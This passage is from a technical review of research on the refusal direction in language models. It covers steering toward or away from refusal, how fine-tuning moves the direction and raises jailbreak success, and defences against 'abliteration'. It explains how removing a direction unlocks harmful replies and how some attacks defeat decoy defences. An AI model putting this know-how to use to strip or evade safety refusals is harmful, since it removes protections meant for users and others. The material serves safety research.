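The reasoning version also differs in the length of its difference in means. To compare layers, Nguyen and colleagues divided this length by the average length of the activations at the same layer. In Llama and Qwen, this ratio peaked in the middle layers, roughly between layers 22 and 30, after supervised fine-tuning and ORPO. After training with reasoning, it rose gradually with no sharp peak. In Gemma, the difference after ORPO was longest in the late layers.

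A developer who switches training methods may therefore have to change the steering layer as well as the vector.

### Recognition layers and execution layers

Nguyen and colleagues tested two ways of choosing which layers to steer. One selects five "recognition layers", where the difference in means is longest relative to the activations. The other selects the five "execution layers" that most influence whether the model refuses.

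They measured influence by activation patching, which means replacing an activation from one run of the model with the activation from another. The model reads a harmful prompt, but at one layer the researchers substitute its activation for a harmless prompt. They then see how far this moves S, the model's preference for a refusing first word over a complying one:

effect = (S patched − S harmful) / (S harmless − S harmful).

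If S is 6 for the harmful prompt, −4 for the harmless one and 1 after patching, the effect is (1 − 6)/(−4 − 6), or 0.5. Patching that layer moved the model halfway from refusing to answering.

In Gemma after supervised fine-tuning, the recognition layers were 27 to 31 and the execution layers were 37 to 41. After training with reasoning, the researchers used layers 22 to 26 for recognition and layers 27, 28, 37, 39 and 40 for execution. Layers 36 and 37 also had long difference vectors, but the researchers left them out of the recognition set to avoid overlap with the execution layers. In Qwen's reasoning version, both sets were layers 31 to 35.

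The labels are an interpretation, because one would expect a long difference vector between harmful and harmless prompts both where the model detects harm and where it is already set to refuse.

### Steering each model with its own vector

The next table shows what happened when Nguyen and colleagues increased the strength of steering towards refusal from 0 to 20. They used 250 jailbreak prompts and 200 MMLU questions from five subjects. All figures are percentages.

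| Model | Layers steered | Successful jailbreaks | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, supervised | recognition | 43.2 → 35.2 | 52.5 → 53.0 |
| Gemma, supervised | execution | 43.2 → 39.6 | 53.5 → 55.5 |
| Gemma, reasoning | recognition | 36.0 → 17.2 | 43.0 → 42.5 |
| Gemma, reasoning | execution | 38.0 → 32.8 | 41.0 → 40.5 |
| Qwen, supervised | recognition | 32.8 → 5.6 | 59.0 → 30.0 |
| Qwen, supervised | execution | 31.2 → 20.4 | 58.5 → 59.0 |
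| Qwen, ORPO | recognition | 16.4 → 7.6 | 49.5 → 34.0 |
| Qwen, ORPO | execution | 18.8 → 8.4 | 57.0 → 56.5 |
| Qwen, reasoning | both sets coincide | 32.4 → 30.8 | 64.5 → 59.0 |

The gap between steering at recognition layers and at execution layers is clearest in Gemma's reasoning version. Steering at recognition layers cut the jailbreak success rate by 18.8 points, while steering at execution layers cut it by 5.8 points according to the paper's main text, or 5.2 according to its detailed results.

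Nguyen and colleagues' results for Qwen don't support their conclusion that recognition layers are consistently the better place to steer. After ORPO, steering at execution layers reduced jailbreaks slightly more and didn't change MMLU accuracy, while steering at recognition layers lowered accuracy by 15.5 points. After supervised fine-tuning, recognition layers do look better at moderate steering strength. Steering there at strength 10 reduced the jailbreak rate to 15.6% with no loss on MMLU, while steering at execution layers reduced it only to 20.4%, at strength 20.

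Some of the advantage in Gemma may come from the relative strength of the steering vector. Residual stream activations grow from layer to layer, and the recognition layers come earlier, so a vector of the same length is larger relative to the activations there. Separating the effect of the layer from the effect of strength would require scaling the vector to the activations at each layer.

The size of the push could also help explain the results in Llama, where MMLU accuracy collapsed.

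| Strength | Llama, supervised | Llama, reasoning | Llama, ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.5 | 31.5 | 28.5 |
| 5 | 16.5 | 24.5 | 11.5 |
| 10 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the collapse to overlap between the parts of Llama that handle safety and those that handle knowledge, but a difference in activation size could also explain it. Gemma models multiply their token vectors by a large factor at the input (about 60 in Gemma 2 9B), so their activations are probably much larger than Llama's. A steering strength that is harmless in Gemma could therefore overwhelm Llama. This is consistent with the high strengths that Joad and colleagues needed in Gemma 2 9B.

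Llama's starting scores are also not far above the 25% expected from guessing, so the model had demonstrated little knowledge that it could lose. An accuracy of 0% means it no longer gave valid answers, either because its text became incoherent or because it refused the questions.

The tests of steering towards refusal did not measure over-refusal, so the drops in successful jailbreaks may have come with many more refusals of harmless requests.

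### Reducing over-refusal

Two of the models refused so many safe prompts that Nguyen and colleagues steered them away from refusal. In Gemma after ORPO, this cut over-refusal on XSTest from 31.6% to 20.4%, or by 28 of the 250 safe prompts. The main text gives the starting rate as 31.2%, but the 31.6% in the detailed results matches the reported fall of 11.2 points. Successful jailbreaks rose only from 3.2% to 4.0%, or by two of the 250 jailbreak prompts, and MMLU accuracy stayed at 45%.

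Qwen after supervised fine-tuning started with a higher rate of wrong refusals, which fell from 63.6% to 44.0%, but its rate of successful jailbreaks rose from 31.2% to 39.6%. This is a much worse trade-off, with 49 fewer wrong refusals and 21 more successful jailbreaks.

Changing a single attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, did not work in either Llama or Gemma. In Gemma after ORPO, over-refusal rose from 30.8% to 33.2% instead of falling. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that many components contribute to refusal in this model, so changing one has little useful effect. In Llama after supervised fine-tuning, the steered model wrote "I" over and over. At strength 0, it repeated the user's question. Adding zero times a vector should change nothing, so the steering software itself must have disturbed the model.

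The same problem appears more mildly in the main results. Qwen after ORPO scored 49.5% on MMLU in one set of runs and 57.0% in the other, although both scores were measured at strength 0, which means no steering. Each result comes from one run. In a separate check, Nguyen and colleagues ran the Gemma ORPO model twice under the same conditions, and it answered 18 of 256 harmless prompts in the second run that it had refused in the first. Differences of a few points in these experiments therefore mean little, but the 18.8-point fall in Gemma and the collapse in Llama are too large to dismiss as variation between runs.

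### What the nine models leave untested

Nguyen and colleagues computed a new vector for each model they steered. They did not add one model's vector to another in their main experiments or appendices, so their results apply only to recomputed vectors. Transferring a vector would be easy to test with the models they trained, for example by adding the vector from Gemma's supervised version to its ORPO version. The cosine similarity of 0.72 to 0.8 in the later layers gives some reason to expect this to work. The reasoning version would be a harder test.

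All nine models have 8 or 9 billion parameters, so the experiment can't show whether the choice of training method matters as much in larger ones. It also doesn't cover further fine-tuning of a finished chat model, which usually starts from an established refusal direction instead of creating one.

### Mapping a vector into another model

A developer can also translate a vector from one model to another with an affine map, which multiplies an activation by a matrix and adds a fixed vector. The matrix and fixed vector are chosen to best predict the second model's activations from the first's when both models run on the same ordinary text. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, did this with Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and report that a mapped refusal vector had about the same effect as one computed on the model itself. They used only 15 replies at each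 strength, and the two models belong to the same family and use the same tokenizer. They also mention concurrent work that had mixed or negative results with affine maps. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) develops maps that link several layers of one model to several layers of another. For an update to a single model, recomputing a difference in means takes far less work than learning a map from the ten million tokens that Bello and colleagues used, so mapping makes more sense for vectors that are hard to recompute. Mapping may not fix forward transfer from a base model either, because a map can only translate what the first model's vector already represents.

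## How later fine-tuning moves the direction and weakens steering

Fine-tuning a chat model tends to weaken its refusals, even when the new data are unrelated to safety. Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, trained the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B on 6,659 reasoning problems with worked solutions and 10,000 everyday dialogues. After this training, the average success rate across six sets of harmful prompts, four of them jailbreaks, rose from 6% to 61% for Llama 2, from 6% to 71% for Llama 3 and from 19% to 69% for Qwen2.

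Du, Fan and colleagues (a different team from the Du, Li and colleagues of the previous section) attribute the weakening of a model's own refusals after fine-tuning to drift in the refusal direction. If they are right, this drift could also weaken the effect of any steering vector stored before the fine-tuning.

### How far the direction moves

They trained each model for ten epochs, or passes through the data. At several checkpoints, they recomputed the difference in means at the last token of the prompt in each layer and compared it with the original direction using cosine similarity. The direction moved most in the first epoch and only a little in the last five. In both Llama models, the drift tended to grow with depth. In Qwen2, it was largest in the middle layers but still strong in the deep ones. They attribute the fast early drift to the high initial loss, which makes the first weight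 updates large.

In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) measured drift in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B after fine-tuning each model on three tasks in turn (Python code, German summaries and science questions), with 5,000 examples per task. The table shows averages over three task orders.

| | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity with the original direction | 0.737 | 0.891 |
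| Length of the difference in means | 2.89 → 2.08 | 2.77 → 2.43 |
| Harmful requests that got a harmful reply | 52.1% → 69.6% | 5.8% → 38.3% |
| Harmless prompts refused (OR-Bench's hard set) | 13.0% → 3.9% | 72.4% → 11.1% |

These cosines are easier to interpret than most because the prompts, layer and token position stayed the same. To estimate sampling noise, Joad and colleagues computed a refusal direction from each of 100 small random samples of prompts. The cosines with their reference direction averaged 0.96 and never fell below 0.90. Mistral's drift is far outside that range and Llama's is only just outside it, yet Llama lost more of its safety.

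Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, tracked a four-direction refusal cone in Llama 3.1 8B instead of a single direction. Their drift score is 1 minus the average cosine of the angles between the old and new sets of directions. It reached 0.13 after 200 training steps and 0.31 after 1,000, so drift was again fastest early on. But the attack success rate rose from 7% to 17% in the first 200 steps and then climbed fairly steadily to 41%, even as the drift slowed.

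The two studies differ on where drift is worst in Llama models. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri found the most drift at layer 16 of 32 and much less at layer 24. The difference may come from the models, the training data or the measurement method, so a developer can't assume that a vector from an early or late layer is the safest to keep.

Further training doesn't always move the direction this much. The OLMo versions in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* kept much the same direction after supervised fine-tuning, perhaps because the later training continued to reward refusals.

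### What the old vector does after drift

The toy model in the first section showed that an outdated vector pushes partly sideways. In general, if the old and new directions have cosine similarity c, moving one unit along the old direction moves c units along the new one and √(1 − c²) units perpendicular to it. Moving one full unit along the new direction therefore requires a strength of 1/c.

| Cosine | Along the new direction | Sideways | Strength needed for a full push | Sideways at that strength |
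|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.891 (Llama 3 8B) | 0.89 | 0.45 | 1.12 | 0.51 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.737 (Mistral 7B) | 0.74 | 0.68 | 1.36 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 2.00 | 1.73 |

The table compares directions of length 1, but steering by addition normally uses the full-length difference in means, and fine-tuning shortened this vector. Mistral's old vector has length 2.89, so at strength 1 it pushes 2.89 × 0.737 = 2.13 units along the new direction, while the new vector is 2.08 units long. In Llama, the old vector pushes 2.47 units along the new direction, and the new vector is 2.43 units long. In both models, the old vector pushes about as far along the new direction as the new one does, so there is no need to raise its strength. However, it now also pushes at right angles to the new direction, by 1.95 units in Mistral and 1.26 in Llama.

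All of this assumes that the model responds only to movement along the new direction, which could easily be wrong. Harmful and harmless prompts now differ most, on average, along the new direction, but later layers may still respond to the old one. Dissimilar directions can also have similar effects, as the comparison of eleven kinds of refusal showed. The "sideways" part of the old vector may therefore still push the model towards refusing.

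The old vector may even be more useful for steering than one recomputed after fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, Mistral refused 15% of the harmful test prompts, down from 72%. A vector recomputed from harmful and harmless prompts would move a harmless prompt to where harmful prompts now lie, and the model answers most of those. The old vector was computed when the model still refused most of them.

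Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested how much refusal depended on the recomputed direction by removing it. In the fine-tuned Llama, this eliminated 65% of refusals, close to the 69% in the original model, so a recomputed vector probably still works there. In the fine-tuned Mistral, refusals rose slightly. The Mistral result is weak evidence because there were only 60 test prompts and about nine refusals before the removal, but it suggests that recomputing might not be enough.

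There is some direct evidence that a stored direction can survive fine-tuning. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) took the refusal direction from Llama 2 7B Chat and built it into the weights of a copy fine-tuned on medical data. The success rate of attacks with optimised strings fell from 31% to 4%. Of two other measures of adversarial attacks, one improved from 18.4% to 10.8% and one worsened from 1.4% to 2.8%. The paper inserted the direction at the layer where its procedure located refusal in the fine-tuned model, which need not be the layer the direction came from. A developer might therefore be able to reuse the direction but have to choose the layer again.

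*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports something similar for safety training that produces several refusal directions. In each of three models, two or three directions found during training still worked in the final version, where adding any one of them made the model answer fewer than 10% of harmless prompts. This is a favourable case because the training was meant to strengthen refusal. Outside refusal, *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) found that most steering vectors for maths kept some of their benefit when moved between related Qwen2.5 models and between the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B.

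A stored direction can also remain useful for monitoring. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) computed each audio model's refusal direction before fine-tuning. Projections onto that original direction still separated fine-tuned versions with high jailbreak success rates from those with low rates.

### ProCon: a penalty for moving along the old direction

Du, Fan and colleagues try to prevent drift during fine-tuning with a method called ProCon, short for projection constraint. Before training, they record how far each token of the sample replies lies along the original refusal direction r, scaled to length 1, at every layer. This projection is

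z = r · h.

During training, they add a penalty for any change in it:

loss = task loss + α × the sum of |z now − z at the start| over all layers and reply tokens.

If a token started at 6.4 along the refusal direction and is now at 5.4, it adds α to the loss. Movement in the other dimensions adds nothing, so the model can still use thousands of them to learn the task.

The penalty doesn't mention the difference in means, but we can work out what it does to it. Suppose it kept every projection exactly where it started, for harmful and harmless prompts alike. The two means would then stay the same distance apart along r. The new difference in means would keep all of its old component and could change only by growing sideways, so that

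cos(new, old) = length of old / length of new.

If the old vector has length 5 and grows by 3.75 units at right angles to its original direction, the new length is 6.25 and the cosine between the old and new vectors is 0.8. ProCon therefore limits drift but does not rule it out. It does target the change seen in Mistral, where the component along the old direction fell from 2.89 to 1.53 (2.08 × 0.737), about half its original value.

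In practice the penalty covers less than this derivation assumes. It applies to tokens in the replies, whereas the direction comes from the last token of the prompt. Nearly all ordinary training prompts are also harmless, so in the toy model from the first section, the penalty would hold the harmless mean at 1.4 but would not stop the harmful mean from falling below 6.4.

Du, Fan and colleagues address the second problem by adding 1,000 safety examples to the training data, so that the penalty acts on both sides. They justify this with an argument from Fisher information, a measure of how strongly data constrain a model's parameters. The examples may also help simply by training the model on safety.

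With α at 0.1 or 0.2, the model learned the task as well as before and became somewhat safer, while at 1 or 2 it became safer still but learned less. Because most drift happens early, the researchers also tried a warm-up with a strong penalty, followed by normal fine-tuning without one. The Llama models needed about four warm-up epochs and Qwen2 about 16, which is longer than the normal fine-tuning. Including the safety examples halved these numbers. Keeping a very light penalty after the warm-up made no consistent difference.

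Each cell gives the average attack success rate, then accuracy on the reasoning task, in percent.

| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 6.1 / 41.6 | 5.7 / 73.6 | 18.9 / 63.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.2 / 66.0 | 71.3 / 76.6 | 69.1 / 75.0 |
| Light penalty throughout | 28.8 / 66.2 | 62.7 / 76.4 | 36.3 / 74.8 |
| Strong penalty in warm-up | 20.5 / 66.4 | 37.9 / 77.0 | 33.5 / 75.6 |
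| Safety examples only | 35.3 / 66.8 | not given | not given |
| Warm-up and safety examples | 12.9 / 67.0 | 9.2 / 76.2 | 17.6 / 76.0 |

The full method brought attack success close to its level before fine-tuning, and slightly below it in Qwen2, with almost no loss in task performance. It also worked when the researchers mixed 100 examples of compliance with harmful requests into Llama 2's training data. Attacks then succeeded 67.1% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning, 46.4% with safety examples alone and 15.2% with the full method.

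In Llama 2, adding the penalty to the safety examples clearly helps. Its effect is harder to judge in Llama 3, where a light penalty alone barely helped and the same penalty with safety examples cut attack success to 12.5%. The examples may account for most of that drop, and a run with only the examples would have settled this. The researchers also didn't measure over-refusal, so some of the added safety may have come from the models refusing more requests of all kinds.

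### Whether drift causes the loss of refusals

ProCon reduced both drift and successful attacks, which Du, Fan and colleagues take as strong evidence that drift is a key cause of the damage. But any penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point might do both. A strong penalty also hurts learning, which fits this simpler explanation. To test this, they could have penalised movement along a random direction instead, with α set so that the model learns the task equally well, but they report no such control.

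A method can compete with ProCon without using the refusal direction. One example is SWAT, an earlier method by several of the same researchers, which starts by training mainly the parts of the model where changes do least harm to safety. With SWAT, attacks succeeded 27.8% of the time in Llama 2, 31.4% in Llama 3 and 55.9% in Qwen2, which is worse than ProCon's warm-up in two models and better in one. SPPFT, which freezes the layers that matter most for safety, did much worse than ProCon in Llama 2, where attacks succeeded 47.4% of the time and the task score was 59.6%.

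Du, Fan and colleagues also tried penalising only the last layer. The attack success rate in Llama 2 was then 48.3%, against 28.8% with all layers penalised. They infer that the refusal direction forms gradually across layers. However, Llama 2 7B has 32 layers, so penalising only one also made the total penalty far weaker, unless they raised α to compensate.

Asif and Mohammadi Amiri provide somewhat better evidence for a specific effect. Their method, RefusalGuard, leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains small modules that edit its activations, with a penalty on the part of each edit that lies within the refusal cone. Raising the penalty's weight from 0 (no penalty) to 0.1 cut the drift score from 0.31 to 0.11 and attack success from 41% to 12%, while usefulness fell only from 0.781 to 0.772. Restraining the edits in general would probably have reduced usefulness more, because the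 penalty covers just four of 4,096 dimensions. Still, nobody has ruled out that penalising four random dimensions would also help.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado ran the most informative test, which separated two ways of protecting refusals. They mixed the same 500 prompts, 350 harmful and 150 harmless, into each task's training data. In one condition, the model learned to imitate safe replies to these prompts. In another, it learned to reproduce the original model's output scores for those replies, whatever the original model tended to do. A third condition combined the two. Neither method uses the refusal direction in training.

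Each cell shows the cosine with the original direction, then the percentage of harmful requests that got a harmful reply, then the percentage of OR-Bench's hard harmless prompts the model refused.

| Training | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1 / 52.1 / 13.0 | 1 / 5.8 / 72.4 |
| Tasks only | 0.737 / 69.6 / 3.9 | 0.891 / 38.3 / 11.1 |
| Imitating safe replies | 0.718 / 1.0 / 66.4 | 0.827 / 1.2 / 77.2 |
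| Matching the original outputs | 0.976 / 46.7 / 18.1 | 0.995 / 4.9 / 74.9 |
| Both | 0.960 / 7.1 / 60.5 | 0.992 / 1.4 / 72.3 |

Training on safe replies rotated the refusal direction slightly more than training on the tasks alone, but it nearly eliminated harmful replies. Two versions of Mistral whose directions had almost the same cosine with the original refused 15% and 99% of harmful prompts. Drift by itself therefore doesn't weaken refusals, and a developer can't use it to tell whether an update made a model more or less safe.

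Matching the original outputs kept the direction almost fixed and also kept the model's behaviour close to the original, including its faults. Mistral still answered nearly half of the harmful requests, and Llama still refused three quarters of the hard harmless prompts. We would expect this if drift were mostly a result of a model changing how it treats harmful prompts. But the drift in ordinary fine-tuning could also do some damage of its own, and ProCon may well work partly by preventing that.

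After Llama was fine-tuned to imitate safe replies, removing the recomputed direction eliminated only 6% of its refusals. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested only one direction and one layer, and they note that another direction or layer might account for the remaining refusals.

### When the steering is written into the weights

Steering normally runs as extra code alongside the model, but developers can also build some kinds of steering into the weights, which is convenient for a model they plan to release. Glass and colleagues tested whether such edits survive further training. They used five chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and two edits, one that suppresses refusal and one that shortens replies. They then trained each edited model in two ways, for a total of 20 runs.

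One way was supervised fine-tuning on 262,144 general examples. The researchers estimate that 0.1% of these were refusals. The other was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model rates the model's own replies and gives harmful ones low scores. The table shows what percentage of 100 harmful prompts each model refused.

| Model | Original | After the edit | Then supervised fine-tuning | Or RLHF |
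|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97 | 8 | 63 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 | 1 | 51 | 1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 98 | 4 | 45 | 3 |
| Qwen3 14B | 99 | 12 | 86 | 14 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 60 | 4 | 62 | 10 |

The researchers measure how much of an edit's effect remains as

preservation = (original − after training) / (original − after the edit).

For Llama 3 8B after supervised fine-tuning, this is (98 − 45)/(98 − 4), or 56%. On average, the refusal edit kept 31% of its effect after supervised fine-tuning and 98% after RLHF. The brevity edit kept an average of 73% after supervised fine-tuning, but results varied by model. All three Llama models kept the whole effect, Qwen3 kept 29% and SOLAR kept none.

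About 260 refusals among 262,144 examples were evidently enough to bring back much of the refusal, and the models were probably relearning something they could still largely do. Glass and colleagues conclude that an edit fades to the extent that later training works against it. This fits the refusal results, since the data contained refusals, but it doesn't explain why SOLAR lost its brevity, since few examples specifically encouraged long replies. The amount of training may also matter. RLHF used a learning rate ten times lower and fewer than half as many steps, and it changed the weights along the refusal direction only a third as much. The researchers warn against attributing the gap to the methods themselves.

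Later training left the edits almost entirely in place, even where the old behaviour returned. Glass and colleagues found that it reversed an average of 0.4% of the edit's change along the steering direction, and no more than 2% in any run. Across the 20 runs, the fraction reversed did not correlate significantly with how much of the old behaviour came back.

The low figure is less surprising given how little training changed the weights along the steering direction. The change averaged only 1.2% of their original size in that direction, so training couldn't have restored much more than that even if every change had pointed the right way. In the runs that allowed a direct comparison, the change was nearly perpendicular to the pattern the edit had removed, at about 86 degrees, so most of it did not help restore that pattern.

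In the Llama models, the edit had removed the refusal direction from everything the layers write to the residual stream, and supervised fine-tuning restored less than 2% of it. The models still went back to refusing about half of the harmful prompts, so these refusals must have relied mainly on other directions. Glass and colleagues expect that steering along the old direction would no longer suppress them, but they didn't test this.

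They also didn't test steering towards refusal. Their edits can only weaken or amplify what a model already writes along a direction, and the same weights can't be edited to add a fixed vector to every activation. Adding the old vector might still make these models refuse, because adding a direction can cause refusal even when a model's refusals don't normally depend on it. Glass and colleagues recommend steering with a vector kept outside the weights when developers can run extra code beside the model, because the vector is easy to recompute and replace after fine-tuning.

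## Training that spreads refusal over many directions

Anyone who can download a model's weights can remove its refusal direction, and most chat models then answer most harmful requests. Some researchers have responded by training models whose refusals don't depend on any single direction. These methods deliberately change the refusal direction, which ProCon tries to keep in place.

Nearly all tests of such models measure whether refusals survive an attempt to remove them. But a developer who steers a model needs to know whether adding a vector still makes it refuse and whether steering can still reduce over-refusal.

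### Longer refusals

Chat models tend to refuse in a few stock phrases. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suggest that this uniformity concentrates refusal in one direction. Removing that direction is commonly called "abliteration". They had GPT-4o write longer refusals to 4,289 harmful prompts. Each reply gives a neutral overview of the topic, refuses, and then gives an ethical reason. For example, the reply to a question about how to fake email addresses for phishing explains what email spoofing is before declining. They added 5,711 ordinary requests with normal answers and fine-tuned three chat models on the full set.

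The table shows results on 550 harmful questions and on tests of general ability. Each cell gives the figures before and after removing the main refusal direction. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better. The other columns are percentages.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Coherent replies | MMLU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, original | 100.0 → 20.7 | 100.0 → 100.0 | 47.5 → 46.8 | 14.1 → 18.5 |
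| Llama 2 7B, extended refusals | 100.0 → 92.7 | 100.0 → 89.1 | 46.4 → 41.8 | 16.7 → 20.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, original | 93.1 → 15.1 | 100.0 → 100.0 | 65.6 → 64.0 | 21.6 → 22.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, extended refusals | 100.0 → 90.9 | 100.0 → 98.7 | 65.0 → 64.5 | 23.7 → 25.4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, original | 93.8 → 13.6 | 100.0 → 100.0 | 60.9 → 59.6 | 24.1 → 24.7 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, extended refusals | 100.0 → 96.7 | 100.0 → 96.2 | 59.6 → 54.4 | 26.7 → 49.5 |

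The training lowered MMLU scores by about one point and raised perplexity by two to three points. Removing the direction damaged two of the retrained models more than their originals, which fits the idea that refusal had become more entangled with other abilities. The refusal rates depend somewhat on the judge. With Llama Guard as a second judge, the smaller Qwen model's rate was 89.3% instead of 96.7%.

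Abu Shairah and colleagues didn't train a comparison model on short refusals to the same 4,289 prompts, so some of the robustness may come from the extra safety training rather than the longer format. They also didn't count how many directions carry refusal in the new models. *Fool's Gold* (2026) describes the method as spreading refusal over many token positions, which is not the same as spreading it over many directions. The new models refuse only after writing an overview, so a direction measured just before the reply may mostly represent harmfulness, as in Gemma's reasoning version.

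This delay would also complicate steering. Arditi and colleagues chose their vector with a quick score based on whether the first word of a reply is a typical start of a refusal. That score would be misleading for a model that opens with an overview, so a developer would have to generate and judge whole replies. The recomputed vector may also be shorter. At Llama's last layer, the distance between the average harmful and harmless activations fell from 112.0 to 74.6 after the training. If the layers used for steering changed as much, a recomputed vector at strength 1 would move activations about a third less.

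### Varied openings and stable rank

*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, published in August 2026, offers an explanation of how stock phrases could produce a single direction. When a model trains on a refusal that begins with the token r, the loss on that first token pushes the last layer's activation along

w_r − (p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + …),

where each w is the output vector for one token in the vocabulary and each p is the probability the model currently gives that token. If every refusal starts with "I", every harmful prompt gets a push containing the same vector w_r. Different openings give different pushes.

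The study measures this concentration with the stable rank. Take a matrix M with one row per harmful prompt, each row being the prompt's activation minus the average harmless activation. Then

stable rank = ‖M‖_F² / ‖M‖₂².

The numerator, the squared Frobenius norm, is the sum of the squared entries. The denominator, the squared spectral norm, is the most that any single direction can contribute to that sum. Three pairs of made-up activations show how the ratio behaves.

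| Two rows of M | Squared Frobenius norm | Squared spectral norm | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) and (5, 0) | 50 | 50 | 1 |
| (4, 3) and (4, −3) | 50 | 32 | 1.56 |
| (5, 0) and (0, 5) | 50 | 25 | 2 |

In the middle row, the best single direction is (1, 0), which accounts for 4² + 4² = 32. Removing it would leave 3 units of each activation.

For the list of first tokens, the formula reduces to the number of refusals divided by the count of the most common opening. If 80 refusals use four openings 20 times each, the stable rank is 4. If 50 of the 80 start with "I" and the other three openings share the remaining 30, the stable rank is 80/50, or 1.6. Adding a few unusual refusals to a dataset therefore barely raises the stable rank when one opening dominates.

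To test the idea, the study fine-tuned copies of OLMo 2 1B to refuse 40 chemistry questions that the model had previously answered. Each copy's refusals began with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different tokens, used equally often. The study compared the copies at the point where each first refused at least 60% of the questions. Copies with more varied openings had activations with a higher stable rank, and removing one direction suppressed fewer of their refusals.

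This small experiment used one model with one billion parameters, and varied openings are probably not a complete defence, according to the study. The mechanism may still help explain extended refusals, because their overviews start with the topic of the request and so their first words vary. Abu Shairah and colleagues didn't measure stable rank, but anyone with their models could measure it.

### Defences from late 2026

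Several newer defences hide the refusal signal or make it harder to measure.

- Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, edits the weights to replace the signal with random stand-ins that later layers can still read. It cost Llama 3 8B little, but Gemma 2 9B's score on school maths fell from 56.2% to 33.6%.
- Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, add a strong false signal on harmful prompts, so that anyone measuring the refusal direction finds the decoy. Across six model families, removing the measured direction then unlocked fewer than 10% of harmful requests, although more persistent attacks still reached 65% on Llama 3 8B.
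- Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, fine-tune a model until harmful and harmless prompts overlap along the difference in means, while training it to keep its old behaviour. On a harm scale from 0 to 1, removal raised the original Qwen2.5 7B to 0.80 and the defended version to only 0.05.

A model can also get a low harm score because its replies are incoherent. When Brugere and colleagues tested Truong's method on Qwen2.5 7B, only 54% of the model's replies were coherent.

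After the decoy method has been applied, a refusal vector stored before the defence would probably work better than a recomputed one, contrary to the usual advice to recompute after a change. In three of the defended models, a recomputed difference in means had a cosine similarity of about 0 with the real refusal direction in the middle of the affected layers, so adding it would probably do little to cause refusals. The stored vector should still point along the real direction, and the mechanism it acts on is still there. Muhamed and colleagues didn't test this. The decoy grows roughly with the square of how far an activation lies along the real direction, so a strong push applied before the decoy's layers could have large side effects.

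### When hardening concentrates refusal

Training meant to make refusal robust doesn't always spread it over many directions. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) studied Llama 2 7B after training with deliberate disturbances to its activations. Two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation in the differences between harmful and harmless prompts, up from 54% in the original model, although the researchers had expected the disturbances to disperse refusal.

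With its own refusal direction removed, the retrained model refused 16.9% of harmful prompts, compared with 20.4% for the original, a difference that could be due to chance. The vector from the retrained model was the most effective of those tested on all three versions of Llama in the study. If the same holds when adding the vector, this kind of training would make steering easier, but the study tested only removal, and only in versions of one old model.

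### Adding a direction where removing one fails

Arditi and colleagues called the refusal direction both necessary and sufficient for refusal. Removing it tests whether it is necessary, but steering towards refusal only requires it to be sufficient. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) notes that adding the vector at a single layer is enough.

A model can keep refusing after one refusal direction is removed and still be easy to steer toward refusal. Suppose a toy model refuses when either of two signals is above 3, and harmful prompts have signals (5, 5). Removing the first signal leaves (0, 5), so the model still refuses. Adding either (5, 0) or (0, 5) to a harmless prompt at (0, 0) makes the model refuse, so the backup signal that protects refusal from removal also gives the developer a second way to trigger it.

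But the difference in means may be a poor steering vector for such a model. Suppose half of the harmful prompts have signals (5, 0) and the other half (0, 5). The difference in means is then (2.5, 2.5), and adding it at strength 1 leaves both signals below the threshold, so the strength has to exceed 1.2. With four signals instead of two, the strength has to exceed 2.4, and the push must be more than 6 units long, compared with 3 units along any one signal. Spreading refusal could therefore make ordinary steering require a larger push without making it impossible.

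*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* tests this most directly. Adding any one of several working directions made its trained models refuse most harmless prompts. Searching for individual directions may also help. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* used gradients to find directions that caused refusals in every model tested, and in most of them these directions worked slightly more reliably than the difference in means.

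There is weaker evidence of the same asymmetry in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that reasons before it answers. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) measured a refusal direction at the end of the prompt and found that removing it turned only 4% of refusals into coherent answers. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026), adding a direction made a GPT-OSS model refuse 53% of jailbreak prompts. However, the two studies used different directions and prompts. The test of whether adding the direction also affected harmless prompts gave unusable output, so the model may have been refusing indiscriminately.

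### Clamping and condition rules

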